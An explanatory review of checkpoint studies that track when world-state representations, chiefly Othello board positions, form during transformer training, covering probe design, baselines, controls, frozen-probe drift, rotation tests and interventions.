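# When world-state representations form during training: what studies of saved checkpoints show

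## What a checkpoint study is

A checkpoint study examines a neural network at many stages of its training. As the network trains, the experimenters save copies of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Each copy is called a checkpoint. After training, they run the same test on every checkpoint and plot the results against training time.

Some checkpoint studies examine world states. A world state is the hidden situation that generates or constrains a sequence, such as the board position behind a list of moves. The training data contain only the sequence, so if the finished network encodes the board position in its internal activity, that encoding formed during training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to investigate when it formed.

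### Next-token prediction and the loss

The networks in these studies learn to predict the next token. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a move in a game. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and training adjusts the weights so that more probability falls on the token that did follow. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over N predictions:

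L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(next token | tokens so far)

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a network gives the correct token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69 nats. If it gives the token a probability of one hundredth, the loss is 4.61 nats. The lowest possible loss is usually above zero. For example, if a player picks at random from ten legal moves, the best possible predictor gives each move a probability of one tenth, and its loss is 2.30 nats. Excess loss is the network's loss minus this minimum. Experimenters can calculate it when they wrote the rules that generated the data, but nobody knows the minimum for ordinary text.

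Each training step feeds the network a batch of sequences and changes the weights slightly. Papers mark training time in steps or in tokens. The language model in *OPEN-1B* (2026), a detailed record of one training run, trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. The loss on each new batch is noisy because some batches are harder than others, so a fixed set of held-out text gives a better measure. In the *OPEN-1B* run, a simple curve accounted for 71% of the variation in the training loss and 93% in the held-out loss.

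### Layers and the residual stream

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the vector h after layer ℓ as

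h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

leaving out some rescaling. This running sum is the residual stream. Anything that an early layer writes into it stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer a final linear map, the readout, converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. A researcher can stop the calculation between any two layers and examine the vector there.

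Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define what it means for such a vector to contain a world state. Their definition involves the world, the data observed from it, the network's internal state, and a simplified description of the world. The internal state contains a model of the world if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps it onto that description. For Othello-GPT, the subject of *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, the data are lists of moves and the description is the content of each square. The function has to be simple because a sufficiently powerful one could work out the board from the moves by itself, so its success wouldn't show that the network had done so. For the same reason, the definition counts a world model as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the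 same answer.

### The procedure

A typical study goes through five steps.

1. The experimenters train a network on next-token prediction and save checkpoints along the way, ideally including one from before the first step.
2. They prepare a set of inputs and label each with its true world state, which they can calculate because they know the rules behind the data. They run the same inputs through every checkpoint and record the residual stream at a chosen layer and position.
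3. They fit a probe, a small model that predicts the label from the recorded vector. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant and converts the result into probabilities. Only the probe's own numbers change during fitting; the checkpoint's weights stay as they were.
4. They score the probe on inputs that played no part in fitting it. A common arrangement is to fit on 80% of the examples and score on the other 20%.
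5. They plot the score against training time, with the held-out loss at the same checkpoints beside it.

The score means little unless it is compared with a floor, the score a probe can reach without the representation in question, for example on an untrained network. Since probing happens after training, the experimenters can repeat steps 2 to 5 for any layer and any feature they can label without retraining the network, but only at checkpoints that were saved.

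### When, how fast and in what order

The onset of a feature is the first checkpoint at which its probe score clearly exceeds the floor. This is a practical rule, and others are possible. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a language model that fills in blanked-out words, and dated changes by the sharpest upward bend in a curve f. They chose a window Δ and looked for the step t with the largest value of

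[f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)]

which is the gain over the next Δ steps minus the gain over the last Δ. The answer depends on the window. A short one tends to pick out noise, and a long one can blur two nearby bends into one.

How fast a score rises is separate from when it starts to rise. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguished speed from timing by fitting an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token of a held-out text. Each curve is described by its total drop, its steepness λ, and the time τ of its midpoint. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) trained on 300 billion tokens, they found that most of the drop for a given token came in one short stretch, whose timing varied between tokens. The average over all tokens still fell smoothly, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence that everything inside the network develops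 gradually.

A plot of several features can also show which is learned first, but the answer may depend on which point on each curve is compared. Suppose one feature's score starts rising at step 1,000 and climbs slowly until step 50,000, while another's starts rising at step 5,000 and levels off by step 8,000. The slower feature has the earlier onset but the later midpoint. Researchers who claim that one feature "is learned before" another should specify which point they mean.

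### A measure of abruptness

Words like "sudden" and "gradual" need a number behind them. A convenient one is the share of training that passes while the score goes from 10% to 90% of its total rise:

w = (t₉₀ − t₁₀) / T

Here t₁₀ and t₉₀ are the steps at which the score has risen 10% and 90% of the way from its starting level to its highest level, and T is the length of the run. Engineers use the same two marks to measure the rise time of an electrical signal. Leaving out the two ends helps because curves often approach their final value slowly, and a little noise can shift the apparent start or finish by many steps.

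A score that rises linearly throughout training has w = 0.8. A score with w = 0.01 makes most of its rise within 1% of the run. For an S-shaped curve like those Wang and colleagues fitted, the 10% and 90% marks are about 4.4/λ apart, so w is about 4.4/(λT).

A drawback of this measure is that it depends on when training stops. If a run is extended to twice its total length after the score has levelled off, w halves, even though the rise took the same number of steps. Comparisons between runs of different lengths should therefore also include t₁₀ and t₉₀.

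### Linear and logarithmic axes

The choice of horizontal axis can change the look of a curve completely. Take a run of 100,000 steps in which the probe's remaining error follows a power law, so that the score at step t is

s(t) = 1 − t^(−1/4)

Every tenfold increase in steps removes the same fraction of the remaining error, about 44%. No step is special.

| Step | Score | Position along a linear axis | Position along a logarithmic axis |
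|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.001% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.01% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 1% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 10% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 0.94 | 100% | 100% |

The score passes 10% of its total rise between steps 1 and 2 and 90% at about step 1,940. On a linear axis, this part of the rise takes up 2% of the width, so the curve looks almost vertical at the left edge and then nearly flat. On a logarithmic axis, it takes up 62% of the width and looks like a gradual slope. This is because the gain per step, t^(−5/4)/4, shrinks about 5,600-fold between step 1 and step 1,000, while the gain per unit of ln t, t^(−1/4)/4, shrinks only 5.6-fold.

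Late in training, a logarithmic axis has the opposite effect and makes a gradual climb look sudden. For example, a score might stay at its floor until step 10,000 and then climb in a straight line until step 90,000. Its w would be 0.64, which is close to the value for the steadiest possible climb. But the stretch from t₁₀ to t₉₀, steps 18,000 to 82,000, would take up only 13% of the logarithmic axis, near the end.

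Training time can be plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis, and neither is the correct one. Many studies use a logarithmic axis because so much happens early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), for example, dated the first appearance of several kinds of specialised attention component to the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in three language models, a period that a linear axis would squeeze into a sliver of the plot. Readers should check the axis before judging by eye how abrupt a change is.

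Chen and colleagues checked whether an apparent jump could have occurred because the network's weights began to move faster at that moment, compressing the change into fewer training steps. They replotted their curves against the size of the weights, their distance from their starting values, and the approximate length of the path they had travelled. The jumps remained in all three plots.

### Checkpoint spacing

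A plot doesn't show what happened between two checkpoints, and the line joining them is a guess. If the experimenters in the last example had saved checkpoints only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the score would have been at its floor in the first five and at its maximum in the sixth, so a climb that took 80,000 steps would have looked like a single jump.

Xu counted "attention sinks", attention components (heads) that concentrate on the first token whatever the text. In the model OLMo 1B, they made up 7.4% of all heads at 117 billion tokens and 70.3% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint in his sample. Xu calls this a sharp transition and contrasts it with a gradual ramp in a related model, OLMoE, where the share rose from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42.2% at 104 billion. But the two models gained sinks at nearly the same average rate, 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens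 in OLMo and 0.46 in OLMoE. The contrast comes largely from the logarithmic axis, on which the gap from 117 to 264 billion is much narrower than the gap from 20 to 104 billion. OLMo's sinks may well have formed in a burst between the two checkpoints, but these checkpoints are too far apart to show whether they did.

Widely spaced checkpoints also make it harder to tell when features form and in what order. An onset can only be placed between the last checkpoint at the floor and the first one above it, and the order of two features is known only if these intervals do not overlap. In a third model, Pythia 1B, Xu found that attention sinks and another type of head both appeared between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and he attributes their apparent coincidence to the spacing of the checkpoints. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with a public set of BERT checkpoints, which were too far apart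 to time a spike that was clear in their own, more densely saved runs.

### Why the timing matters

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, likens the study of finished networks to anatomy and the study of their training to embryology. The practical reason to study training is that it can reveal relationships that are not visible in the finished network. Chen and colleagues looked at 25 finished BERT models and found no correlation between how closely attention followed the grammatical links between words and how well the model judged grammar. During training, however, attention to grammatical links spiked first, during a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and the ability to judge difficult sentences improved afterwards. This order suggested that the ability depended on the attention pattern, but two things can develop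 in sequence without one depending on the other. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the dependence by penalising the attention pattern throughout training, and the grammatical improvement did not appear.

A representation can also form before it affects a network's output, so tests of the output may date it too late. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that, at training step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell from the internal vectors whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb did not yet reflect this. In a smaller Pythia model, replacing the readout at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 cut the loss by 1.50 nats without changing the internal vectors, so those vectors already contained useful information that the earlier readout did not use.

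Some researchers hope to use such lags to detect an unwanted capability inside a network before it shows in behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence so far is retrospective, because researchers identify a structure in the finished network and then search the saved checkpoints for its beginnings.

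## What a probe trained at each checkpoint can and cannot show

Most checkpoint studies train a new probe on the activations of each checkpoint. The scores are hard to interpret because each probe also learns. If scores rise over training, the network may have begun to compute the world state, or it may only have rearranged information it already carried into a form that is easier to extract. If scores are high from the first checkpoint, the probe may have learned to compute the state itself, or the inputs may reveal it directly.

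A list of Othello moves completely determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from the moves alone. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) notes that such a probe could do the same from any vectors that preserve the whole input. Even an untrained network may preserve much of its input in scrambled form, so the probe's accuracy could be close to 100% at every checkpoint. A weaker probe's accuracy rises over training, but the rise shows only that the board has become easier to recover for a probe of that kind, fitted on that many examples.

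### Floors, ceilings and headroom

An October 2026 paper by Garg (2026), *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. The experimenter first declares a restricted set of inputs that leaves out the calculation of interest. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from those restricted inputs, and the ceiling is the best score it can reach from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

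U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means the probe predicts the world state no better than the restricted inputs alone do, and a value of 1 means it predicts the world state as well as the full input allows. A negative value means the probe does worse than the restricted inputs alone.

Garg applied this to the released Othello-GPT. In Othello, a new disc flips any line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of the same colour, so the colour of a square can change many times after someone plays there. The restricted inputs recorded who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but not the flips. A predictor trained on these inputs got about 80% of squares right, against 46% for guessing. The highest possible accuracy is 100%, because the moves determine the board. Garg then fitted probes to the network's activations on randomly played legal games.

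| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white / empty | Linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black / white / empty | Nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine / theirs / empty | Linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The probe's accuracy of 0.745 is far above chance, but disc placement explains all of it. This result doesn't depend on using a stronger type of predictor for the floor, since a linear predictor on the same restricted inputs reached 0.76, also higher than the probe.

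The labels in the last row come from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Because the players alternate, the direction that represents a black disc at one move represents a white disc at the next, and a linear probe cannot adjust for whose turn it is. Researchers who studied checkpoints with only linear probes and black/white labels could easily have concluded that no board representation ever formed.

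Expressing scores as a share of headroom also changes how a training curve reads. Suppose the linear mine/theirs score climbs from 0.46 at the first checkpoint to 0.986 at the last. Two thirds of that climb lies below the floor of 0.81 and is no evidence that the network computes flips. The onset moves to the checkpoint where the curve clearly passes 0.81. A score of 0.90 looks nearly finished but covers only 47% of the headroom. The 10% mark used to measure abruptness moves from a score of 0.51 to 0.83. As long as every checkpoint is tested on the same inputs, the floor and ceiling stay constant, and the conversion changes only the scale of the vertical axis.

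Changing the test inputs changes the reference points too. Garg also trained transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, and probed them for the total weight that the studies deserved. On noisier studies, the probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about that weight. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the share of headroom recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score doesn't indicate a damaged representation.

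The floor depends on which inputs the researcher chooses to include. Garg's Othello floor was 0.62 with only the move number and the location of the square. Adding information about the last four moves raised it to 0.66, and using the full placement history raised it to about 0.80. A rule of thumb for guessing flips would have raised it further. Garg recommends reporting several floors, ordered from the least to the most informative inputs.

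*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probed a language model for moral content during training and found a later onset with a stricter test. The standard probe succeeded from step 1,000, but it could do so by detecting morally loaded words alone. A probe for moral meaning that depends on how the words combine succeeded only from step 5,000.

### Controls and what each rules out

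The easiest control to run in a checkpoint study is the untrained network at step 0. It has the same architecture and receives the same inputs as later checkpoints, so if the same probe scores much higher on a later one, training must have changed something. This baseline can be surprisingly high. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) cites the error rates that Li and colleagues obtained with nonlinear probes, which were 26.2% on an untrained Othello network (about 74% accuracy) and 1.7% on the trained one. Studies of map coordinates also use an untrained network as a baseline.

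A step-0 baseline can also be too low. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes scored only 34% to 37% on an untrained network, while always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game scored 61.8%. Even the nonlinear probes' 74% is below Garg's placement floor. Training can make the move history easier to read without teaching the network to compute flips, and a step-0 baseline does not account for that.

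Researchers can test whether a probe is memorising by training it on random labels. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the nonlinear one could have memorised most of its answers.

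*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, which fix a random tag to each word, are unnatural and that the best model for them is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially on a network with random weights, so it depends on the network as well as the probe. Experimenters therefore have to repeat the control at every checkpoint. Selectivity can also change between checkpoints merely because words become easier or harder to identify. Hewitt and Liang saw this effect between two layers of ELMo, where real accuracy was slightly higher in the first layer but selectivity was 5.4 points higher in the second.

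Probes for world states need controls suited to the sequence. In Othello, the board fills up by one disc per move, so a probe can do fairly well using only how far the game has gone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem by shuffling the real labels among examples at the same position in the sequence. Position still predicts the shuffled labels as well as it did the real ones, but nothing else in the vector can help predict them. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls at every layer tested. Work on programs in the toy language Karel uses a different control, reassigning the meanings of the program's commands.

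Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the network's vectors. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its probabilities to compress the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. If there are K possible labels and t₁ of them in the first block, the total cost in bits is

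L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | vector, probe trained on earlier blocks)

where the sum runs over all the later labels. If the vectors have a clear structure, the probe needs few examples and the code is short.

On ELMo's input layer, a probe with two hidden layers predicted random tags more accurately than real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones took 173. On the next layer, the probe was 5.6 points more accurate on real tags (97.5% against 91.9%), but the random tags took more than five times as many bits.

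Description length is especially useful late in training, when accuracy has levelled off but the encoding may still be getting cleaner. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) measured it for nine language tasks across 290 checkpoints and expressed each result as a percentage of the value at step 0. Description length still needs to be compared with a baseline, because a shortcut in the inputs, such as disc placement, also reduces it.

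Probe size is easier to control. Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer of their nonlinear probe from 1,000 units to 10. Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 97.2% on real tags and from 92.8% to 80.6% on random tags. Dropout, a common restraint that randomly switches off parts of a probe's input during fitting, did not reliably help.

The type of probe, number of examples, amount of fitting and search over settings should also be the same at every checkpoint. Otherwise a late checkpoint may score higher because its probe had more data, fitting or tuning. Choosing the best layer by its test score is a common mistake. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, excluded one of their older plots for that reason.

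Absolute scores still depend on how many examples the probe is trained on. Garg trained a nonlinear black/white probe on about 4,700 positions per square, and it reached 89.2%. Nanda and colleagues list 98.7% for a nonlinear probe on the same network. The gap is smaller for linear mine/theirs probes, which scored 98.6% in Garg's study and 99.6% in Nanda and colleagues'. Garg used fewer examples than the original work and treats the scores as lower bounds. With a nonlinear probe, a study that used few examples could place the onset of a representation much later than one that used many.

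### Fresh and frozen probes

A frozen probe avoids part of the problem because experimenters fit it on one checkpoint, often the last, and apply it unchanged to the others. A high score on another checkpoint means that the checkpoint encodes the information in the same directions. A low score could mean that the information is absent or that the checkpoint encodes it in different directions.

If a network encodes the colour of a square along the horizontal axis of a plane at one checkpoint and along the vertical axis at the next, a frozen probe that reads the horizontal axis detects nothing at the second checkpoint, although a fresh probe does as well as before. If the encoding turns by an angle θ, the frozen probe detects a fraction cos θ of the signal, or half at 60°. Turns of this size are realistic, since Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that angles of around 60° were normal between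 the subspaces their probes used at different checkpoints of a single run.

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a frozen probe with freshly trained ones while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model underwent reinforcement learning on code. The probes predicted which task the prompt had assigned to a particular name. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the fresh probes' score fell from 0.864 to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that these figures do not show how much of the change was rotation and how much was lost information.

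The drift can be fast. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that frozen probes on small transformers fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information had survived, because a linear map with an offset, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found the same pattern in finished language models, where fine-tuning often degraded frozen probes but retraining them on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance.

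Sometimes a probe gives wrong readings only because its threshold is wrong. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on Sudoku solutions and probed it for which digits each row, column and box already contained. They fitted the probes at the end of the clues and applied them unchanged to later steps of the solution. The share of completely correct readings fell towards zero because the old thresholds no longer suited the grid as it filled up. But the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, stayed at 1.0.

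The same thing can happen when the weights change. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), refitting the probe after an update hardly changed the AUC, but the frozen threshold gave the wrong false-alarm rate. Re-estimating the mean activation achieved about three quarters of the possible correction. Experimenters should therefore subtract each checkpoint's own mean activation before applying a frozen probe.

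### Testing for rotation

Experimenters can test directly whether an encoding has rotated. They run the same inputs through checkpoints a and b and collect the vectors in two matrices, Xₐ and X_b, with one row per input and the means removed. They then look for the matrix R that minimises

‖XₐR − X_b‖, subject to RᵀR = I

Under this constraint, R can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. Finding the best R is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of XₐᵀX_b is UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) used this method to place language models of ten different sizes in a common space, and the method works equally well for checkpoints of one run.

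Fitting R requires no world-state labels. The experimenters apply R to new inputs from checkpoint a, score the outputs with the probe frozen at checkpoint b, and compare three results.

| Frozen probe | Frozen probe after rotation | Fresh probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The encoding was already in place |
| Low | High | High | The encoding existed but has since rotated |
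| Low | Low | High | The variable was readable, but in a form that rotation does not explain |
| Low | Low | Low | This kind of probe finds no encoding at checkpoint a |

The case in the third row is probably common. Dingeto examined three failed probes, one on a later checkpoint of the same run and two on networks trained from other seeds. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it also required some stretching, in 16 to 64 dimensions.

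The test has its own weaknesses. A rotation of a 512-dimensional residual stream has 130,816 free parameters, so a reliable fit needs many inputs. The fit also gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most, so it may leave a weak board signal misaligned. A more flexible linear map helps with this, but a linear probe applied after a linear map is still a linear function of the original vector, so it cannot outperform the best possible fresh linear probe. The test can therefore trace an encoding through training but cannot find one that fresh linear probes would miss.

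### Scoring squares and scoring boards

The scoring rule can make a gradual change look sudden. An Othello board has 64 squares. If a probe reads each square correctly with probability p, and errors on different squares are independent, it reads the whole board correctly with probability p⁶⁴.

| Accuracy per square | Fully correct boards |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 3.8% |
| 98% | 27% |
| 99% | 53% |
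| 99.9% | 94% |

Suppose a probe's accuracy per square rises in a straight line from 60% to 100% over a training run. Then w, the share of training between the 10% and 90% marks, is 0.80. For the same probe on the same checkpoints, the share of fully correct boards stays below 10% until 91% of training is over and passes 90% just before the end, so its w is about 0.08.

Real errors are not independent, because one missed flip can spoil a whole line of discs, so they cluster on some boards. With 90% accuracy per square, the share of fully correct boards could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how the errors are distributed. With 99% accuracy per square, the range is 36% to 99%. Experimenters should therefore measure both per-square and whole-board accuracy at each checkpoint instead of deriving one from the other. If whole-board accuracy jumps while per-square accuracy climbs steadily,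 the jump alone is not evidence of an abrupt change in the network.

### What interventions add

A probe score shows that a variable is readable, but the network may not use it. Dingeto trained networks with an extra objective that kept chosen facts readable. Newly trained probes recovered those facts almost perfectly, but replacing the vectors that held them hardly changed the networks' behaviour.

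To test whether a network uses a representation, experimenters change its activations and observe the output. Nanda and colleagues took the directions their probes had found for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" and added them to the residual stream, so that it encoded a board with one square altered while the move list still described the original board. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention made the network's moves fit the altered board much more closely. Flipping a disc reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

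Repeating an intervention at several checkpoints gives a second training curve. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, a public language model, on prompts that paired names with tasks. When the model answered with the wrong task, they pushed its activations towards the correct answer, towards the answer their probe had read, or in a random direction of the same size.

| Training step | Wrong answers | Repaired, correct target | Repaired, probe's target | Repaired, random direction |
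|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 1,000, even a push towards the correct answer did almost nothing. By step 8,000, it repaired 80% of the errors, while a push towards the probe's answer repaired only 19%. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 183 of the 298 errors. If only the probe's answers had been tested, the model would have seemed to start responding later than it did. However, the layer of the intervention differed between checkpoints, which may account for some of the change.

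A successful intervention shows that changing a direction can change the output, but the network may have other ways to reach the same answer. Nanda and colleagues found that, from the middle of a game onwards, Othello-GPT often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. Altering the board encoding in those positions still changed its moves. They suggest that the network also has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty.

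## Board positions in Othello and chess models

Board games suit checkpoint studies because the rules determine the world state exactly, so experimenters can label as much data as they need. Researchers have examined fully trained Othello networks in detail but have published much less about how the board encoding develops during training. The most informative evidence on this comes from a study that traced the gradients responsible for the encoding.

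### Othello-GPT

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square where it traps and flips at least one opposing disc in a row, column or diagonal. For example, if a row reads black, white, white, empty, Black can play on the empty square, and both white discs turn black. A player with no legal move misses a turn. A game lasts at most 60 moves.

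Othello-GPT's only input is a list of the squares played, with one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers, eight attention heads per layer, a residual stream of 512 numbers and 25.3 million parameters in total. Its token vectors start random, so it has to learn even basic facts about the board's layout, such as that C4 is next to B4.

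Because the moves are random, the best possible predictor gives every legal move the same probability. Learning strategy would not improve a network's predictions, but the network does have to identify the legal moves, which depend on the colours of the discs.

The network's top-ranked move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. To check that the network had not memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was 0.02%.

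Checking only the top-ranked move is a lenient test, because a network can rank a legal move first and still give some probability to illegal ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the finished network gave to all illegal moves. This total rose as games went on and reached 7.1% at move 58.

Li and colleagues also trained a network on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games and held out the rest. Its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, later work found that this network may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this fault.

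### The two ends of the curve

Li and colleagues probed both the untrained and the fully trained Othello-GPT. Their results, given below with ranges across layers where they apply, would be the first and last points on a curve of probe results over training.

| Test | Untrained | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked move is legal | 6.7% | 99.99% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 71–73% | 77–80% |
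| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 74–75% | 89–98% |

The linear probe barely improves because it was trained on the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe on mine/theirs/empty labels, and it reaches 99.6% accuracy on the finished network.

The starting accuracy for that probe is less certain. Nanda and colleagues reported 34% to 37% on an untrained network, about half of what Li and colleagues measured. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be right about 47% of the time, so the lower figures probably reflect a poorly fitted probe. A training curve that started from them would exaggerate the rise in accuracy.

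In the fully trained network, different features become readable at different depths. Empty squares are readable very early. Each token names a square, and a square that has been played on never becomes empty again, so the first attention layer only has to collect the earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues' probe for empty squares scored 76.8% before that layer's attention and 98.9% after it. Colours become readable later, and the mine/theirs/empty probe rose from 90.9% at the first point they measured to 99.6% at the seventh. The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. A probe for these scored 75 out of 100 at the first point and 97 at the sixth, on a measure that penalises both missed flips and false alarms.

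In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe a similar progression across layers. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Features for corners and edges were prominent in layer 1, features for central squares in layers 2 and 4, and features for discs that can no longer flip in layers 2 to 4. All of these measurements come from one finished network, so they don't show the order in which the features formed during training. Training adjusts every layer from the first step, so a feature in layer 1 need not have formed before a feature in layer 4.

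Chess networks, like Othello networks, seem to represent the board by the end of training. Karvonen trained a language model on the moves of chess games in 2024, and according to Cao and colleagues, researchers can read the board state from its activations.

### What exists between the ends

A brief literature search found no study that tracked probe accuracy across closely spaced checkpoints of an Othello network. The closest study tracked behaviour instead. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks of several sizes and periodically measured, during training, the share of predicted moves that were legal, using 29,500 predictions from 500 games. They fitted board probes only after training, and probe accuracy at a given layer was similar whether the network had one, four or eight layers in total.

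The most useful public material comes from Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, who trained networks on standard Othello and three variants:

- NoMidFlip flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line.
- DelFlank removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and also changes the starting position and the rule for legal moves.
- Iago is standard Othello with scrambled names for the squares.

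Some of the networks learned a single game and others a mixture of two. Chawla and colleagues scored them with a version of excess loss that allows comparison between games:

α = 1 − (excess loss of the network) / (excess loss of a uniform guess over all moves)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is the best possible. The network trained on standard Othello scored 0.995, so it had eliminated 99.5% of the avoidable loss.

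Chawla and colleagues confirm that the trained checkpoints are public but do not list them. A mirrored copy of the model card from Chawla's account (aviralchawla) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists checkpoints for seven networks at epochs 1, 5, 50, 150 and 250, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The card lists one board probe per layer for each game a network learned, with no separate probes for different epochs. Chawla and colleagues do not report probe scores over training.

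Anyone could fit new probes to these five checkpoints, but the resulting curve might miss the whole rise in probe accuracy. For the network trained on standard Othello, epoch 1 ends after 20 million games, or about 4,900 steps. Another Othello network, described below, had a readable board encoding after 5,000 steps and only 5.1 million games. The comparison is loose because that network was smaller and its learning rate was 20 times higher, but the MetaOthello encoding may already have been largely in place at the first checkpoint. The last two checkpoints probably add little, since Chawla and colleagues report that training converged well before epoch 250. The code, data and seed are public, so the most informative experiment would be to rerun the first epoch, 0.4% of the full training, and save checkpoints every few steps.

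Such a rerun could also split the board score into parts. None of the studies described here plots these parts over training, but the rules of the games and the fully trained networks give some idea of what to expect.

A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colours at random would be right about 73% of the time. This is close to what linear probes score on an untrained network and below Garg's placement floor. Li and colleagues point out that occupancy is a linear function of the moves, so it should become readable before colour. Accuracy on the colour of occupied squares therefore needs to be plotted separately.

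A disc in a corner can never lie between two others, so it never flips, and its colour depends only on who placed it. Discs near the centre can flip many times. If flips are the difficult part, accuracy should become high for corners well before it does for central squares.

Early positions in an Othello game involve few flips. In the finished network, Li and colleagues found that moderately sized nonlinear probes were most accurate for squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not for too long. They suggest that the network takes time to represent a change and later partly loses that information. This pattern occurs over the course of a game, and a similar one may or may not occur over the course of training.

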